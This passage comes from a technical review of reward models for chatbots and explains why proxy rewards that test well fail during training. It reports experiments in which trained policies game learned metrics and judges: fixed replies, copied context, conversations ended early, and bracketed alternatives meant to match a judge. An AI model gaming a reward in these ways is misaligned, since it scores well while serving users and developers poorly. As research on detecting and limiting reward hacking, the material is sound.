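The same study compares two measures as training rewards, which few studies do. The standard success measure for MultiWOZ inserts a system's replies into a recorded conversation without changing what the user says, so the user may answer a question the system never asked. Across the four systems, this measure correlated at −0.46 with human-reported success. One system was trained on this measure and another on a critic's estimates. Each beat the other on the measure it was trained on, and the system trained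 on the standard measure outscored even the human operators on it, 94.8% to 82.3%. But paid users reported success about equally often with both systems (63.25% and 63.00%) and gave them similar ratings (3.44 and 3.34). The critic agreed better with people, but training on its estimates did not produce a better policy. The two systems also used different training algorithms, which may have hidden an advantage of training on the critic's estimates.

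### Predicting what the user does next

Few users leave ratings, but nearly all leave other evidence of their reaction, such as a long answer, an angry one or none at all. MILABOT's results suggest caution about using conversation length as a signal, even though it is easy to record. In the first live test, the highest-rated policy had the second-shortest chats, averaging 30 utterances. The log-trained policy's chats averaged 38, but it was rated no higher than the rule-based policy.

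In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) compared several such signals. Their data came from public conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot and included 3.1 million of its replies. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation and a candidate reply how the user would respond. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidates, and the classifier picked one. Crowd workers compared these choices with ordinary BlenderBot replies, with five voting on each pair. They judged 100 pairs for each signal, then another 100 for each of the more promising signals, excluding "answers at all" and "answers in 5 words or more". GPT-3.5 judged whether 200 replies for each signal were controversial or unfriendly. The lead in the table is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

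| Predicted user reaction | Classifier accuracy | Lead over ordinary replies | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Answers at all | 67.8% | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Answers in 20 words or more | 76.1% | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Answers in 5 words or more | 62.4% | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| The same, and not negatively | 60.3% | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
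| The same, and positively | 67.0% | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| The same, and joyfully | 67.5% | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

A classifier's accuracy (guessing gives 50%) did not reliably predict how well its choices performed. The second most accurate classifier, which predicted whether the user would answer at all, was the only one whose choices did not win more often than they lost (32 wins and 33 losses). The least accurate classifier's choices had a lead of 8.5 points. Accuracy here measures how predictable a reaction is, not whether that reaction indicates a good reply.

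Signals meant to keep users talking tended to increase controversial or unfriendly replies, while signals for positive reactions reduced both. Pang and colleagues suggest that a provoked user is more likely to answer. The evidence for the increase is not strong for any one signal. For example, a rise in unfriendly replies from 9.0% to 12.5% is only seven more out of 200, which could be chance. The evidence is stronger that using the classifier that predicted joy reduced controversial replies, which fell from 34 to 17. Both kinds of signal can also reward the same reply for different reasons. Most of the classifiers made BlenderBot ask for information more often, in up to 60% of replies compared with 32.5% before, and some of the extra questions were off topic.

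Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more turns or words the user would add to the conversation. Accuracy stayed below 60%, so they abandoned those signals, and the experiment covers only the user's next response. It also relies on crowd workers' opinions, so it does not show whether actual users would have written longer or happier answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts the probability that a user will leave a "Love" reaction on an assistant's message. The developers used this prediction to train a moderate version of the assistant and an aggressive version that gave it more weight, then randomly assigned users to one of these or to the baseline. The rate of Love reactions was 9.7% higher with the moderate version than with the baseline, and 28% higher with the aggressive version. The reward model's scores had correctly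 predicted the direction of these changes.

That is a clearer success than MILABOT's, but Love reactions were both the training target and the measure of success. When the developers read the responses, they found that the main change was in the assistant's personality and that the aggressive version had begun to end conversations unnecessarily. Perhaps people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. If so, the reward model could have predicted hearts accurately and still trained the assistant to end conversations too early.

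## Why can a reward model with good test scores fail during training?

A test set shows how a reward model scores responses that people or earlier systems have already written. Training searches for the responses that the reward model scores highest and makes the policy produce more of them. These include both very good responses and ones that the reward model overrates. Test metrics average over all the responses in the test set, so a few badly overrated ones hardly affect them.

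### One bad response in a thousand

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 candidate responses to a message, and people would give each score from 1 to 5 to 200 of them. A reward model predicts 999 of these scores exactly but gives a 6 to one response that deserves a 1. The squared error on that response is 25, so the MSE is 0.025, compared with 2 for a baseline that always predicts 3. The Pearson correlation is 0.994. But a system that picks the response with the highest predicted score will pick the bad one.

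A test set of 100 of these responses, chosen at random, would leave it out nine times in ten, and the model would then have a correlation of 1 and an MSE of 0.

The damage depends on how widely the system searches. The table shows the average results of best-of-n sampling when all $n$ responses are different.

| Responses drawn | Predicted score of the one kept | True score of the one kept |
|---|---|---|
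| 1 | 3.01 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 4.44 | 4.42 |
| 16 | 4.99 | 4.91 |
| 100 | 5.10 | 4.60 |
| 500 | 5.50 | 3.00 |
| 1,000 | 6.00 | 1.00 |

With four candidates, this reward model is almost as useful as a perfect one. The true score peaks at about 18 candidates and then falls, while the predicted score keeps rising. With 500 candidates, the system does no better than choosing at random.

An overrated response can cause this failure even if its reward is only slightly higher than the others. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The first has a true acceptability of 0.9 and a reward of 0.62, the second has an acceptability of 0.6 and a reward of 0.48, and the system produces each of them 49% of the time. The third appears only 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4, but its reward is 0.64. Reward and acceptability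 have a correlation of 0.88 over the outputs the system normally produces, yet a policy that maximises the reward always produces the third output, which is the least acceptable.

Some errors, such as a constant shift in every score, are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that whether errors matter depends on how they relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

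### AutoJudge could rank replies but not train a chatbot

Deriu and Cieliebak (2019), in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, ran into this problem with a reward model called AutoJudge. They had five chatbots talk to themselves, which produced 500 dialogues, and three crowd workers rated each of the 5,000 turns from 1 to 5. AutoJudge's predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.573 with the human ratings, and the correlation was still 0.544 on dialogues from a chatbot left out of its training data. These results are respectable because the ratings were noisy, with a median Spearman correlation of only 0.403 between two workers.

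AutoJudge also worked for choosing replies. Deriu and Cieliebak had it pick from the five chatbots' proposals at each turn, and people gave the resulting dialogues an average rating of 3.47. The best single chatbot scored 3.31, and the average of the five was 2.74. With 100 dialogues per system, the lead over the best chatbot could be due to chance, but AutoJudge clearly did better than picking at random.

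AutoJudge's predictions then served as the reward for reinforcement learning. The return rose from 21.74 to 37.41 over 80 episodes, but the dialogues became "often incoherent or completely useless".

Deriu and Cieliebak think AutoJudge failed because it had not seen enough kinds of bad reply. In the ranking experiment, every candidate came from one of the finished chatbots in its training data. During reinforcement learning, the policy produced empty replies, repeated itself or gave the same answer to everything. The rated dialogues contained no such replies, and AutoJudge tended to score them highly. Leaving out one chatbot probably failed to expose this weakness because that chatbot was also a finished system with ordinary faults. Deriu and Cieliebak tried adding artificial bad examples to the training data, but this lowered the correlation to 0.50 and did not improve the policy.

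### Searching for replies that learned metrics overrate

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) stress-tested six automatic metrics for evaluating chatbots for this failure in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*. They treated each metric as a reward model and used reinforcement learning to train BlenderBot to maximise it on three collections of conversations.

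Each of the 18 combinations was run ten times. In the highest-scoring run for each combination, the policy gave one fixed reply whatever the user said in 13 cases, copied parts of the context in three, and filled a fixed sentence pattern with words from the context in two. In 15 of the 18 cases, the policy's replies scored higher than real human replies.

The table gives results for two of the metrics. USR Ret is trained to distinguish real replies from random ones, and USR MLM scores how predictable a reply's words are. Correlations with human ratings are Spearman.

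| Metric and conversations | Correlation with people | Ordinary BlenderBot | Human replies | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR Ret, DailyDialog | 0.56 | 0.440 | 0.928 | 0.998 (copies) |
| USR Ret, Empathetic Dialogues | 0.52 | 0.935 | 0.891 | 0.994 (copies) |
| USR Ret, Persona-Chat | 0.61 | 0.847 | 0.927 | 0.977 (fixed reply) |
| USR MLM, DailyDialog | 0.14 | 0.426 | 0.409 | 0.505 (fixed reply) |
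| USR MLM, Empathetic Dialogues | 0.45 | 0.298 | 0.384 | 0.912 (fixed reply) |
| USR MLM, Persona-Chat | 0.30 | 0.185 | 0.267 | 0.852 (fixed reply) |

On Persona-Chat, the policy trained on USR MLM answered everyone as a stay-at-home mother trying to work out what to do with her life, including, in one example, someone who had just introduced himself as a musician.

USR Ret's results are more worrying because its correlations with human ratings were among the highest of the six metrics. The replies in that test came from people and from chatbots of varying quality, and a metric can do well on them by recognising replies that fit the topic. Random replies share few words with the context, so a model that learns to reject them may treat shared words as a sign of quality and give high scores to replies that copy the context.

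Deriu and colleagues were looking for the worst case. They kept the best of ten runs and used the metric's score alone as the reward, with no penalty for moving away from ordinary BlenderBot. The experiment shows that some nonsense scores highly and that reinforcement learning can find it. A developer who stops training earlier or adds such a penalty might still improve the model.

### Over-optimisation curves

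To decide when to stop, a developer needs to know how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Measuring this with people takes a very large number of judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

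They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. If every response the new policy gives is 20 times as likely as before, the divergence is $\log 20$, or about 3. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 for $n=4$ and 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$.

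With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. A larger $\alpha$ means faster improvement, and a larger $\beta$ means the improvement stops sooner. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ with height $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ for best-of-n, and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with height $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

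With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak gain and moves the peak to about 200 billion samples, far too many to draw in practice. A fairly small improvement in robustness can therefore keep practical uses of best-of-n from passing the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. That prediction is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they already had. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

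Larger proxy reward models did better. For best-of-n, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed about the same and $\beta$ fell, so the larger models allowed more training before quality declined. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner.

More preference data also raised the gold score, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, but they found weak evidence that reward models with the same log loss on held-out pairs held up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data. If that were generally true, developers could learn most of what they need from an ordinary test score, at least when comparing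 models of the same design.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the effect of data in a larger experiment. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable gain in gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also conclude that the permitted KL divergence should grow with $\log M$, so doubling the data justifies increasing it by only about 0.7. They used best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning that reweights sampled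 responses, so their result has not been tested in an actual training run.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Ordinary random error does not explain the decline. Suppose each prediction equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and quality is normally distributed too. Each extra point of predicted score then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)}+\text{Var(noise)}}$$

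points of true quality. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, this is 0.8. The policy improves less than its scores suggest, but it does keep improving.

Quality falls only if the errors are worse among the responses with the highest predicted scores, as in the 1,000-response example. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy starts producing responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers might always be better in the reward model's training data. A reward model that learns this rule will keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after they have become far too long. Gao and colleagues had seen this fault in other experiments with InstructGPT.

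"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning did not prevent overoptimization. The penalty acted like stopping training earlier, and did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. The paper warns that this result may depend on the training settings. It also found that reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method can't be applied to the other.

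The gold model is a reward model of the same general kind as the proxies, so they may share weaknesses that people don't have. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what they want. In practice, over-optimisation could therefore begin earlier than it does in these curves.

### Accuracy falls as the policy moves

If unfamiliar responses are the cause, a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses should fall during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tracked this accuracy for two reward models as policies learned to summarise Reddit posts. The models, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, performed about equally well at the start, but the smaller one lost accuracy substantially faster. A test before training would have missed this difference, which suggests that reward models with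 equal test scores can differ in robustness.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to restore the lost accuracy without collecting new labels. Their method retrains the reward model on the original comparisons with importance weighting, as in MILABOT's forecasts, so that pairs the current policy is more likely to produce count for more:

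$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The first test used a toy problem in which the policy picks points on a plane. The reward model was accurate around the policy's starting position but quickly became less accurate as the policy moved away. The true reward rose and then fell. Retraining with the weights made the reward model accurate around the new position, and the policy came close to the best possible reward after three rounds.

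The method also helped language models, though here Ackermann and colleagues report the policy's quality, not the reward model's accuracy. On the Reddit summaries, a gold model preferred a 1-billion-parameter policy's outputs to the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary training and 73.6% with the method.

Much of this gain may not come from the reward model. The method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy after each round, which lets training go further. In a separate comparison with one run per method, ordinary training reached 59.6%, moving the reference point alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. That leaves about four of the twelve points for the reweighted reward model. The reweighting in the language experiments was also very weak, because Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable.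 A pair that had become a million times less likely still counted about 99% as much as before. The toy problem is good evidence for the mechanism, but the language results are weaker evidence that reweighting fixes the problem.

Reweighting also can't supply examples that are missing from the data. AutoJudge's training data had no empty replies, so no choice of weights could have taught it that they were bad. New labels on the current policy's responses could have taught it this. If training covers the same distance in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning implies an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. A second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$ and a third only $0.41\,\beta d$. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the rounds' distances can be added. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining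 on updated human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the benefit shrinks with each iteration.

### A judge's rewards and real human replies

Language-model judges can fail in the same way. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small language model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. A judge compared each prediction with the person's real reply and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including the same information.

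The researchers had checked these two criteria beforehand, and Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated with human scores at above 0.5 on both. They dropped two other criteria, intention and style, because the correlations were only about 0.35. Claude was too expensive to use for training, so they used a small Qwen model whose scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5. If Claude's correlation with people and Qwen's correlation with Claude were both only slightly above 0.5, Qwen's scores might not agree with people's.

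The table shows the results for the judge-trained models and for two models trained directly on the real replies. The log-probability measures how likely the real human reply is under each model, with values closer to zero meaning more likely. For the last column, two annotators compared 100 of each model's replies with the real ones without knowing which was which.

| Model | Final judge reward (out of 2) | Log-probability of real replies | Preferred to the real reply |
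|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge reward, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge reward, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Trained on real replies, no reasoning | | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Trained on real replies, with reasoning | | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's rewards rose throughout training while real human replies became less likely under the model. The version that reasoned before answering received higher rewards but predicted human replies less accurately. Both versions learned to write long replies full of reassurance and repeated details. Some replies included several alternatives in brackets, presumably so that one would match the human reply. Gandhi and colleagues added filters and a reward based on length, but the model learned other tricks. These tricks worked less well when Claude was the judge, so a stronger judge might have delayed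 the problem.

The log-probability measures resemblance to human conversation, the subject of this experiment, rather than the quality of a reply. In one conversation, someone says that their cat has run away and that they still hope she will come back. The real reply shares the hope and then asks whether they will ever get another pet. A model that simply offered sympathy might be kinder, but it would score badly if it gave the question about a new pet a low probability. Reinforcement learning can also lower the log-probability by concentrating a policy's probability on one good reply, which leaves little for any other. For a developer of an assistant, a fall in this measure is therefore not proof of harm.

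The annotators' choices are closer to a test of quality, because the annotators picked the more natural and appropriate reply. The judge-trained models won no comparisons. The sample is small, but a drop from 36.5% to zero is too large to be due to chance.

### Testing the reward model on the policy it trains

These failures are a reason to test the reward model again during training, on pairs of fresh responses from the current policy. Once people have chosen the better response in each pair, developers can calculate the reward model's pairwise accuracy. Detecting a fall from 75% to 65% takes about 325 labelled pairs at each stage. Accuracy can also fall because the responses have become more alike, so it helps to have people rate some of them individually too. If the reward model's scores are on the same scale as these ratings, a growing gap between the average score and the average rating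 shows that the reward model has begun to overrate the policy.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for tasks with an answer key, where the key supplies the labels for free. Across 25,600 of the policy's answers, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so over-optimisation is not inevitable. An accurate reward still helped only part of the time, because in 57% of the groups of eight answers that the policy learned from, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, which left the reward almost nothing to distinguish.

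Developers should also read the highest-scored responses. In the 1,000-response example, reading 20 responses at random finds the bad one only 2% of the time, while reading the top 20 always finds it. Before any training, developers can sample many responses per context from the starting policy and read the ones that score highest. This takes little compute, but it only reveals faults that the starting policy already produces occasionally. AutoJudge passed a similar test but failed in reinforcement learning. Training a throwaway policy to exploit the reward model, as Deriu and colleagues did, can reveal faults that the starting policy rarely or never produces.

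Some of the strategies a policy learns for exploiting a reward model can be detected without human labels. Deriu and colleagues measured how often the policy gave its most common reply, how varied its words were and how much each reply overlapped with the context. Simple cut-offs on these measures, such as one reply making up more than 70% of all replies, identified the policy's strategy in 72% of cases. Subtler faults, such as flattery, would pass these checks.

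Finally, developers can *plot the proxy reward and human ratings at several stages of training*. Over-optimisation begins where the ratings start to fall while the proxy reward still rises, and the best policy is the one saved just before that. Ratings are noisy, though, so choosing the highest-rated policy tends to favour those rated too high by chance. If ten saved policies are equally good and each average rating has a standard error of 0.1, the highest will be about 0.15 too high on average. Collecting new ratings for the chosen policy removes this bias.

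## Which reward errors change the policy that is learned?

Over-optimisation starts from reward errors that policy training exploits. Many other errors have no effect on the learned policy, and some affect only the speed of learning. Some harmless errors lower a reward model's correlation or accuracy score, while some serious errors do not.

### Changes that do no harm

If a reward model adds 10 points to the score of every response to one prompt, the best response stays the best, so a policy that maximises the reward behaves as before. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the best response either.

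In RLHF, however, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The policy with the highest value is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

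We can check this by solving the formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

Adding a constant to every response's reward still has no effect, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. Rescaling the rewards does change the policy. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, their true rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 1. The better response ends up with a probability of $e/(1+e)$, or about 0.73. If the reward model's scores are a tenth of that size, the probability is only 0.52, even though the scores still have a correlation of 1 with the true rewards.

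Dividing $\beta$ by ten brings the probability back to 0.73. This doesn't work when the compression differs between prompts. Suppose a reward model gives full-size gaps for small talk and one-tenth gaps for medical questions. With $\beta = 1$, the policy barely learns to prefer the better medical reply. With $\beta = 0.1$, it learns that preference properly but gives the better small-talk reply a probability of almost 1, so small talk loses nearly all its variety.

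Conversations with several turns allow fewer harmless changes to the reward, because even a constant bonus per turn rewards long chats. The bonus that Su and colleagues added to their restaurant guide's reward, $\gamma\phi(\text{next state}) - \phi(\text{current state})$, is still harmless. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this *potential shaping* and cite a proof that any other additive change will lead to entirely different optimal policies for some reward and some environment.

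### Low average error and high regret

*Regret* is the true reward lost by following the policy that the reward model scores highest instead of the best available policy. In the earlier example with 1,000 responses, a policy that maximises the reward model's scores always gives the one overrated response, which is worth 1, when it could give a response worth 5. The regret is 4, the largest possible on that scale, even though the MSE is only 0.025.

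A low average error does limit regret if the test covers the responses that matter. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error on the test distribution. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which any response is more common under the learned policy, or under the truly best one, than in the test. The reward model's average error on either policy's responses is then at most $K\varepsilon$. It can overrate the learned policy by that much and underrate the best policy by that much, so

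$$\text{regret} \le 2K\varepsilon.$$

In the 1,000-response example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.005. The learned policy always gives one response, which the test drew one time in a thousand, so $K$ is 1,000. The bound on regret is therefore 10, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 4. If the test could never have drawn that response, no finite $K$ exists and there is no bound.

The KL penalty limits $K$ when the test responses come from the starting policy. The formula for $\pi^*$ implies that no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of $e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta}$. If true and predicted rewards both lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 1, that factor is 2.7, and an average error of 0.05 lowers the penalised objective by at most 0.27. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 and the bound is too loose to be useful. Low error on the starting policy's responses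 is therefore reassuring mainly when training keeps the policy close to the starting policy.

### EPIC and STARC

Average error also counts differences that don't matter. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that multiplying a reward function by a large enough positive number moves it as far as you like from the original without changing how it ranks policies. Two reward functions with tiny values and opposite signs can have almost no average error between them, even though they rank every pair of policies in opposite orders.

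Gleave and colleagues argue that testing a reward model by training a policy on it takes a lot of compute and can mislead. If the policy does badly, the training algorithm may be at fault. If it does well, the reward model may still have errors that the test environment doesn't expose. For example, suppose a user likes outcome A best, then B, then C, but the reward model ranks them A, C, B. The policy reaches A and passes the test. When A becomes unavailable, the policy goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

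Their alternative is the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) distance. It first puts each reward function $R$ into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $s$ is the state before action $a$, $s'$ is the state after it, and the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. Any potential shaping cancels out. The distance then depends on the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards:

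$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The EPIC distance $D$ is 0 for equivalent reward functions, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most $16K\lVert R\rVert_2 D/(1-\gamma)$, where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward and $K$ depends on how well the test transitions cover those of the two optimal policies. With uniform coverage, $K$ can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different replies of 20 tokens, so the bound is then too loose to be useful for dialogue.

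STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also removes a second harmless difference, between rewards that have the same average over possible outcomes. For example, if a user reacts happily half the time, a reward of 4 for a happy reaction and 0 otherwise has the same average as a reward of 2 for either reaction. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. It also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the reward range, whereas EPIC gives no lower bound. They compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. A standard version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, against 0.778 for EPIC.

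The two methods can give very different results for dialogue. A dialogue's state is naturally defined as the whole conversation so far, including the latest reply, so the reward depends only on the state just reached. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that EPIC then reduces to the distance formula applied to the raw rewards, so it uses the pooled correlation. In the earlier example, where the model picks the worse reply in both contexts, the pooled correlation is 0.8, so the EPIC distance is only 0.32.

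EPIC makes this mistake because it draws states independently, which includes jumps that no conversation could make, such as from a chat about trains straight into one about horror films. A STARC distance can use a standard form that averages only over states that can really follow:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\big].$$

$V(s)$ is the reward that some fixed policy would collect from $s$ onwards. If only the next response counts, $V(s)$ is the average score of the responses to that context. Subtracting this average from each score leaves only the within-context correlation, which is −1 in this example, so the distance is 1, the worst possible value. For single responses, the theory therefore supports the within-context correlation that Landesberg calculated.

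A STARC distance is much harder to obtain for whole conversations. Estimating $V$ takes many conversations with real or simulated users, and the true reward has to come from people who can rate any reply that might occur. The estimates can also be inaccurate. On a simulated robot arm whose state is just 11 numbers, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two reward functions whose actual distance was 0, though their estimates still put the four reward functions they compared with the true one in the right order.

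Both distances also ignore positive rescaling of the reward, even though rescaling can change the learned policy when training uses a KL penalty. They describe how a reward function ranks policies, which doesn't determine how quickly training reaches a good policy.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study that speed. A language model gives each possible response a score called a *logit*, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. In the simplest case, where each response has its own adjustable logit, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty pushes the logit of response $y$ by

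$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $V$ is the average reward over the policy's responses. Responses with above-average rewards go up, and the push is stronger for responses that the policy gives often.

Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often. If a reward model scores them 0 and 1, the policy gradient on the better response's logit is 0.25. If it scores them 0.50 and 0.51, the gradient is 0.0025, and the policy takes 100 times as long to reach any given probability of the better response. The reward model is 100% accurate either way, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher.

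*Reward variance* measures these gaps. It is the variance of the rewards over responses that the policy produces, and it equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such responses. The squared pushes can't add up to more than this variance, so when the variance is low, every push is weak. Razin and colleagues prove a more general result that covers ordinary language models and the KL penalty. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance drops to a thousandth of its value, this minimum time becomes ten times as long.

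They also prove, for the simple kind of policy above, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model while it is fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The accurate model is slow because it gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to generate. The inaccurate one ranks almost every pair wrong, but training is fast because it scores one very good response far above the rest. Accuracy still matters in best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

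Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used the scores of ArmoRM, a large reward model, as the true reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from Pythia's responses. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by other models. They made a sixth reward model by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order. To make the variances comparable, they put all the rewards on the same scale.

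| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from Pythia | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, even training on the unmodified true reward was slower than training on one of the learned models. The learned models' advantage was temporary, because with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner under them and sometimes fell.

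After one pass, the increase in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance across the six reward models, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Variance and accuracy on Pythia's responses rank the five trained models in the same order, so those five can't show which of the two matters. The negative correlation with accuracy on Pythia's responses depends on the squeezed reward, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. The experiment demonstrates that such a reward model exists and behaves as the theory predicts, but not how often developers will encounter one.

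The effect of a reward error also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO, a common method for training language models, divides the rewards for each prompt's sampled responses by their standard deviation. This makes a gap between 0.50 and 0.51 as large as one between 0 and 1, which removes much of the problem if the small gap is real but amplifies noise if it is not.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

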